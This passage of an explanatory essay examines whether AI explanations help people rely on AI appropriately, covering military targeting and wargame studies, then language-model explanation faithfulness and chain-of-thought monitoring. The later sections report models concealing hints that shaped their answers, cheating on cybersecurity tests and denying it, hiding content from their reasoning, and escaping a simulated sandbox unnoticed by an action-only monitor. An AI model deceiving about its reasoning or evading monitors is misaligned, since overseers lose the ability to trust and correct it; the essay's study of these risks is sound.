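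But the games differed in many other ways, including the people, the training, the model and its task, so we cannot tell which difference mattered by comparing them. To find out, an army would need a test like the one suggested for the bank, in which many teams play the same scenario and someone other than the organisers counts the errors each team accepts.

Unlike the speed-dating experiments, wargames also have no known outcomes, since nobody knows how much combat power an imaginary battalion would have left. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, complicated models can make a wargame seem more precise than it is and make people overconfident in its results. When an AI is the umpire, the players may be learning to trust figures that have never been checked against a real battle.

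### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest controlled study of this kind is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler. They built a close replica of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the AI system or human analysts.

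The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* described two possible results in advance. Officers might show automation bias, deferring to the AI's output instead of checking it, because the AI seemed objective. Or they might show algorithm aversion, preferring human analysts' advice even when the AI's was at least as good, because they worried about the AI's limitations and about who would answer for its mistakes.

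Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports on a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

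This is the best military evidence that explanations can make people more willing to use AI. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features also made people evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. But these features may not have explained how the AI reached its output. A commenter on Schneier's post describes them as three items of source data for each strike.

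If so, participants saw some of the evidence about the target, like the documents in the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues. Officers can judge for themselves whether an intercepted phone call suggests that a house contains weapons. The result therefore supports giving officers evidence they can examine, and is less informative about charts of how an algorithm works.

The reader also writes that the second experiment included these data and the first did not. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to receive explanations, and another change between the experiments could have helped close the gap. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the effects, so it is hard to tell how much difference better information would make in a headquarters.

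We also cannot tell whether the participants made better decisions. The gap would close if people approved more of the AI's strikes or fewer of the analysts'. To measure appropriate reliance, the researchers would have to know which strikes were justified.

Officers can also prefer human analysts to an AI without examining every strike carefully. Suppose they approve 95% of the strikes that analysts recommend and 90% of equally good ones from an AI. An experiment would correctly show algorithm aversion, even though the officers might be approving nearly everything with little thought.

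Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants through realistic simulations involving lethal force and recorded their actions rather than relying on a survey. They concluded that people working closely with an AI system do not necessarily take its information into account, contrary to what most researchers had assumed. If people ignore the system altogether, explaining its decisions can hardly help them.

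### War college officers and West Point cadets

Senior officers seem to care about much more than explanations. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint survey, in which officers judged descriptions with randomly varied features, to estimate how much each feature mattered.

The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also considered how well it would balance mission success against harm to soldiers and civilians. None of these factors is an explanation of why an AI recommended something, and some, such as oversight, are not properties of the software.

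Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But he measured it by survey, so his results concern attitudinal trust. He acknowledges that respondents may say what they think their leaders want to hear, which could matter a lot in an organisation with ranks.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured behaviour instead. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tails. They had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft, then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some sources as thoroughly tested and others as still undergoing tests, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

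The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Stated trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all the trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as an estimated share of trials in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
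| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all the trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, even though they reported slightly more trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets also differed from the public in many other ways. For example, they were better at the task, while the public did little better than chance on the practice aircraft, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill.

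Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias, but this conclusion looks doubtful. The 236 cadets made 1,180 judgments about the easier aircraft, and an AI gave advice on about 44% of these, or roughly 520. The analysis includes 516 trials, so it seems to cover nearly all the judgments made with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the cadet switched answers, so a cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

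The finding about wrong advice is more reliable. Wrong advice could lead people into a mistake only if they had been right at first. The cadets were probably right at first more often, so they had more chances to make this mistake, but they did so less often.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the source was described as thoroughly tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). Whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. The public hardly reacted to testing. A short statement about testing therefore affected the cadets' reliance without any explanation of the advice. Relying more on well-tested sources did not help them, because in the experiment those sources were no more accurate than the others, but it would usually be sensible elsewhere.

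Nobody in this study saw an explanation, so it cannot show whether cadets would use one well. It suggests that future officers are not especially inclined to follow a machine's recommendations, at least when they have already made their own judgement and nobody is pressing them to agree.

### Reports of approvals in 20 seconds

*Black Box Warfare* cites reports of very different behaviour in Gaza by operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that scores how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. According to these reports, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and many operators came to trust it so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) traces the revelations about Lavender to articles by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024.

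Accounts differ on how people checked Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. The NZ Herald describes a slower process for algorithms that locate tunnels, rockets and other military targets, in which an intelligence analyst vets recommendations before a senior officer adds them to a bank of targets. Because of that narrower scope, its account does not settle how people checked Lavender's suggestions.

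Even if the reports are accurate, they do not necessarily contradict the experiments. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, suggests that hurried checks probably resulted from a combination of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tiredness. Of these, only automation bias has much to do with trusting the machine. Like the loan officer with her forty files, an officer who distrusts an AI may still approve its suggestions if he has hundreds to get through.

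That pressure could be strong. Checking 37,000 targets would take one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours, or more than 18 years of full-time work. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI that finds 50 a day. Adding targets at that rate without adding people to check them would largely determine how carefully each target is checked.

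Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, an AI-assisted targeting system, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war. The corps needed only 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000, which leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

The experiments may also make soldiers look more cautious than they would be in a war. Participants knew that researchers were studying them, and their decisions could not kill anyone or leave their own side exposed. The Israeli experiments show that military personnel do not automatically defer to AI, but they cannot rule out that officers would defer after weeks of long shifts with a system that had usually seemed right.

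### Should commanders act on advice they cannot understand?

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense treat explainability as relevant to the responsible use of AI in weapons. One argument for requiring explanations comes from the law of war, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians relative to the expected military advantage. Commanders have to make that comparison themselves. If an AI system only labels a building as a target and gives it a score of 87%, they do not know what they would gain by destroying it or how strong the evidence is.

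Another argument concerns responsibility. If a strike kills the wrong people, investigators need to find out what went wrong, and the commander has to justify his decision. However, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes the ability to trace how a system reached an output from accountability, which requires a particular person to answer for what happened. A complete record of the AI's calculations would help investigators, but it would not show whether the commander was right to rely on the AI.

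Commanders may also get worse at judging plans if they regularly follow advice they cannot examine. They would then be less able to spot the AI's mistakes as they relied more heavily on it.

Wood thinks the value of explainable AI to soldiers is easy to exaggerate, but does not oppose it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, such as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. A soldier who fires one needs to know when it will work, but not why it chose a particular radar. Wood argues that when a weapon does use opaque AI, explanations mostly help the engineers who design it and investigate its failures.

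For the people who use such systems, he considers practice as a team more important. He compares AI systems to animals used in combat, whose handlers learn to predict their behavior without being able to explain it fully. He also worries that an explanation could make soldiers underestimate how likely a system is to make mistakes. The Saarland experiment, in which charts kept people closer to wrong scores, somewhat supports this worry.

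This is convincing for a weapon that soldiers can test hundreds of times in realistic conditions, but less so for an AI that recommends a campaign plan, because wars are too rare to give a commander that kind of practice.

Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that commanders planning campaigns should prepare to act on some AI advice they cannot understand. They expect AI to produce better strategies than any human, and think the most original ones will be the hardest to explain. They give the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which made a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as decisive. An AI could reassure a commander with a simpler explanation, but that explanation might have little to do with how the AI reached its plan, and the commander would have no time to check it in battle. A commander who refuses to act on the plan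 may lose to an enemy with fewer scruples about using AI.

One proposal is to replace explanation with cross-checks between several AIs developed by different teams. Artillery crews fire only when independent calculations of the aim agree. Similarly, a recommendation would reach the commander only if the AIs agreed, and a disagreement would alert a human to investigate.

How well this works depends on whether the AIs make different mistakes. Suppose three AIs answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and all wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8%. When they agree, they are therefore wrong only about 1.5% of the time:

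0.008 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 0.015

If the AIs always make the same mistakes, they are no more likely to be right when they agree, and they are still wrong 20% of the time. Hill and Blair suggest using different algorithms or training data to avoid this. But AIs from different companies may still have been trained on many of the same books and wargames, and an army could find it hard to measure before a war how independent their mistakes are.

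The cross-checks may also conflict with the brilliant plans that Hill and Blair want commanders to accept. They compare such plans to General Grant's decision in 1863 to leave his supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate Sherman expected disaster, but the plan worked. Three AIs might well have agreed with Sherman. If only one AI proposed Grant's plan, it would go to a human because the AIs disagreed, and he would again have to judge a plan he could not understand.

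Sherman went along with Grant's Vicksburg plan partly because he knew and trusted Grant. Hill and Blair conclude that AI should also earn trust through results. AlphaGo could earn it by winning games, but an AI that plans wars will have few real results to show. We also remember Vicksburg because it succeeded, and plenty of other plans that looked reckless to experienced officers must have been reckless.

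Hill and Blair also write that leaders in a 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis slowed decisions by questioning an AI's logic. They appear to mean the workshop that Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*. Its participants were experts on technology and the region, and the AI assistant was hypothetical. The experts wanted to know why it would recommend something before they had any confidence in it, and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. The workshop shows what experts ask for, but it doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped them or how long leaders would delay in a real crisis.

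In *Trust in AI*, a RUSI report based on published research and interviews, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that making an AI's workings easier to interpret is not enough to secure trust. Commanders also have to trust the military's purpose in using the AI, the information that goes into it and what comes out. That takes training and experience, and Balis and O'Neill think armed forces will also have to change how their headquarters work. They want commanders to know enough about an AI to challenge it as well as work with it.

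Their report does not test whether such changes would improve decisions, but the rest of the military evidence gives some reason to take the idea seriously. Officers at the Staff College had time to question the umpire and authority to overrule it, and they did both. The officers in the reports about Lavender seem to have had little time, whatever their formal authority. If they had only 20 seconds per target, a clearer explanation would not have helped them much.

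## When the explanation is written by a language model

The umpire at the Staff College and Donovan at the War College were both language models, so officers who wanted reasons had to ask the system that had produced the answer. The bank's chart, by contrast, comes from a separate procedure that measures how much each fact changed the electrician's estimate. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, by producing words that are likely to follow the words before them.

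The loan officer can ask a language model about anything in the file and get a clear answer in seconds. The explanations are also easy to read, and in the experiment by Truss and colleagues they raised people's stated understanding and trust. But the reasons a model gives may not describe what produced its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that developers often adjust models to suit people's preferences, and people like long, detailed answers. A model can therefore learn to write explanations that people like without learning to report how it reached its answers.

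### A note in the file

Suppose the bank gives the electrician's file to a language model, and a colleague has left a note in it: "The branch manager would rather we refused this one." The model recommends refusal. When the officer asks why, it writes that his debts take up a third of his income and that he missed two payments last year. She deletes the note and runs the file again, and the model recommends approval. Because a model can give different answers to the same file, she runs each version several more times and gets the same results.

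The note determined the model's answer, but the model left it out of its stated reasons. The explanation is unfaithful, even though everything in it is true. A faithful explanation would have cited the manager's wishes, which are a poor reason to refuse a loan but one the officer would very much want to know about.

Researchers test models in much the same way. They add a hint to a question, pick out the cases in which it changed the answer, and count how often the model's reasons mention it:

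disclosure rate = cases in which the reasons mention the hint / cases in which the hint changed the answer

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasons mention it for 10 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could fail this kind of test. In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations didn't mention the pattern. Those models are long out of date. Developers have since built reasoning models, which write out their working (often called a chain of thought) before they answer. One might hope that this working would include whatever influenced the answer.

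A language model's explanation often reflects how it reached its answer, but the measured rate depends on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports tests of reasoning models from several families. A language model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the cases as faithful, while a second method, which combined pattern-matching with another model, put the figure at 82.6%. The two methods differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion.

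One likely reason is that a model can mention a hint without admitting that it affected the decision. A model might write that the branch manager would prefer a refusal, then argue entirely from the electrician's debts. Careful readers could disagree about whether it had disclosed the note's influence. On these figures, the models left out what had influenced them in roughly a sixth to a third of cases.

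The loan officer could be worse off than these averages suggest. The models disclosed hints that applied social pressure, as the manager's note does, less often than hints that involved breaking rules. They also often acknowledged a hint in their working but left it out of their final answer, so an officer who saw only the answer would learn less than the researchers did.

Asking the model directly may not help much. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning, which changed their answers, and then checked how the models explained those answers. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, the models hardly ever mentioned it. Qwen3-235B, which disclosed plausible insertions much more often, still disclosed only 17.9% of the extreme ones. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026)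 reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked.

If the officer asks the model whether the manager's note affected its recommendation, a "no" is therefore weak evidence that it didn't. Rerunning the file without the note is a much better test. Like the staff officers who reran a turn with weaker artillery, she can do this without knowing how the model works, but she has to suspect the note first.

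### Hard problems without written steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) made a good case that a model's written reasoning would stay informative, at least on hard problems. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which go through a fixed number of processing stages for each word they write. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps than that, the model has to use its text as working memory, writing down intermediate results and reading them back, much as a person does a long sum on paper. Anyone who can read the text can then follow at least part of the reasoning.

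The argument doesn't apply to problems that a model can solve without writing anything down, and models can solve increasingly hard problems this way. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks models could complete without written reasoning had doubled roughly every year.

In December 2026, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report on how easily people or other programs can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. It found that many of the properties this depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to figures from the report in a Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing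 any working. Earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken about 2.7 years, though the two teams may not have used comparable problems.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training also tend to reason better without written steps. This is one reason the company's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

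This removes one reason to believe a particular explanation, though it doesn't show that the explanation is false. The steps a model writes out reveal something about how it reached an answer if it couldn't have reached it without writing them. If it could have, the steps may have had little to do with the answer.

AISI also instructed models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. A bank that told its model never to mention postcodes might therefore get explanations without postcodes, whether or not postcodes had affected the model's decisions. Because the models were explicitly instructed, the test doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

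Written reasoning is still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so, and that longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. A developer could use a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly, though this would take more computing power.

A monitor that sees only a model's actions can miss a lot. In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated computer environment with weak protections while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. When Claude Mythos 5.2 made an attempt, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched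 off.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer, as with the maze routes. Kim and colleagues distinguish between reasons why an answer is correct and an account of how the model reached it. The loan officer risks mistaking the reasons for such an account.

Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them interpreted its explanations as at least a rough description of how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed. One of them said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

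In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. Theta gave the right answer to half of the questions, and participants never found out which. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table shows the average of two figures: people's accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

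| What came with the answer | Agreed with Theta when it was right | Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, although the 4.6-point rise for wrong answers might be due to chance. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires.

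Explanations look worse in this experiment than they would with a more accurate model, so a bank may still have reason to provide them along with sources. Adding an explanation to the sources made people 6.5 percentage points more accurate when Theta was right and 8.7 points less accurate when it was wrong. By the formula used earlier for the loan officer's 100 cases, the gain and the loss cancel out when the model is right about 57% of the time. If the two effects stayed the same, people using a model that was right 90% of the time would be correct in about 74% of cases with sources and explanations, and 69% with sources alone. A bank might still prefer sources alone if following wrong advice was especially expensive.

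The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that gap may be due to differences between people who open sources and people who don't. The links were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor ones could make a wrong answer look credible.

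Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, people wanted to ask one 65.3% of the time if it gave only its answer, but 27.6% of the time if it also gave an explanation. The drop was about as large when Theta was right. Being able to ask a language model further questions is of little use if its first explanation satisfies people who still have good reason to ask.

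People did notice some bad explanations. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation didn't contradict itself (p = 0.002). According to one of the three, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half.

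However, the contradictions occurred in the explanations for only three questions and were not added at random, so people may have found those wrong answers easier to doubt even without the contradictions. Better models will presumably contradict themselves less often, including when they are wrong, and users may lose this warning sign.

### Does persuasive wording matter?

A developer can also ask a model to explain its answer more persuasively. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Some people also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of 20 decisions, participants rated their confidence and learned whether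 they had been right.

The researchers expected people to follow the AI more and make worse decisions as the explanations became more persuasive. But only the neutral explanations clearly raised reliance, and no kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. The rise in reliance tapered off with the extreme explanations, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off.

The researchers also looked at confidence calibration, here meaning how closely people's confidence matched their accuracy. Well-calibrated people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The researchers found no evidence that any kind of explanation improved or worsened calibration.

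People who read an explanation followed the mostly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate themselves. An unplanned analysis suggests that this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling when to reject it, and those who also read an explanation seemed worse at this. Bansal and colleagues had found much the same with beer reviews and law-school questions.

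People also took longer to decide when the explanations were extremely persuasive, even though the researchers started timing only after the whole text had appeared. The researchers compared GPT-4o's explanations with texts by newer models and did not expect people to react very differently to them, but they did not test this. Participants got feedback after every decision, which a loan officer usually does not, so they could learn to discount overconfident explanations.

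### The layouts people prefer

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six ways of laying out a language model's reasoning on 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research using each layout, and the researchers kept only the problems it got right every time. They then inserted a single error into some of the solutions and asked participants to find it. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how much they would rely on each layout, and chose a favourite.

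| Layout | Favourite | Saw an error in a correct solution | Found the inserted error | Would rely on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step working | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
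| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured layouts but judge answers better with plain step-by-step working. The second claim has better support. People found the inserted error far more often in the plain steps than in the solution with a plan, but almost as many people chose the plain steps as their favourite (11) as chose the plan (13).

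The false alarm rates are less informative because each participant checked one solution per layout, and only some of these were correct. The gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably about three answers. The error-detection results aren't perfectly comparable across layouts either, because the researchers inserted errors into the factual research problems for only two of the six layouts.

People's opinions were of some use as a guide. When asked which layout made errors easiest to detect, they most often chose the plain steps. But when asked which gave them the most confidence in a decision, 16 chose the plan and four chose the plain steps. A bank that chose a layout because it made its officers feel confident could end up with one that hides mistakes.

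Plain steps probably work well because a reader can check them one line at a time. A plan adds more to read and may sound sensible even when the calculation is wrong. This fits the idea that explanations help when they make answers easier to check, as ChatGPT-5's comments on each option seem to have done for the law-school questions that Cohen and colleagues used.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on a model's own account by examining the numbers it computes between reading a question and writing an answer. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

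This is more informative than a hint test, which can show that an explanation left something out but not what happened instead. In principle, the same approach could show whether the manager's note had affected the electrician's application, even if nobody had thought to delete the note.

Turning such findings into an explanation for a loan officer is much harder. Adding two numbers is a much smaller task than judging a long file, and a full account of the calculations behind a recommendation would be too long to read. Somebody has to decide which parts matter and describe them in words. If another language model does this, the officer is again reading a fluent text that she can't check against its source. Kim and colleagues note that even developers find it extremely difficult to judge whether an explanation is faithful.

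The officer might also trust a faithful explanation less than an unfaithful one. A mixture of rough estimates and odd shortcuts would sound less convincing than a tidy paragraph about debts and instalments, even if the shortcuts worked well. And even if she knew how the model actually reached its answer, she still would not know whether the electrician will repay.

For now, specialists are the more likely users. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three parts of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. An auditor has weeks to study a model and the training to understand the results, while the loan officer has a few minutes per file. Even specialists still need to read what a model writes, because other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder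 to monitor* (2026).

A narrower kind of explanation looks more achievable. Specialists could choose a few influences that should never affect a loan, such as a manager's personal preference, and build a detector for each. The officer would see only a short warning, for example that the note had probably affected the recommendation. Such a warning could be faithful and easy to use, because it would address a single question and the bank could measure how often it was wrong. The bank could also get a similar warning without looking inside the model, by automatically rerunning each file with the suspect item removed.

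Both approaches can find only influences that somebody thought to look for. The officer would also have to act on the warning, and many people in the Saarland experiment seem to have missed the clues in their charts.
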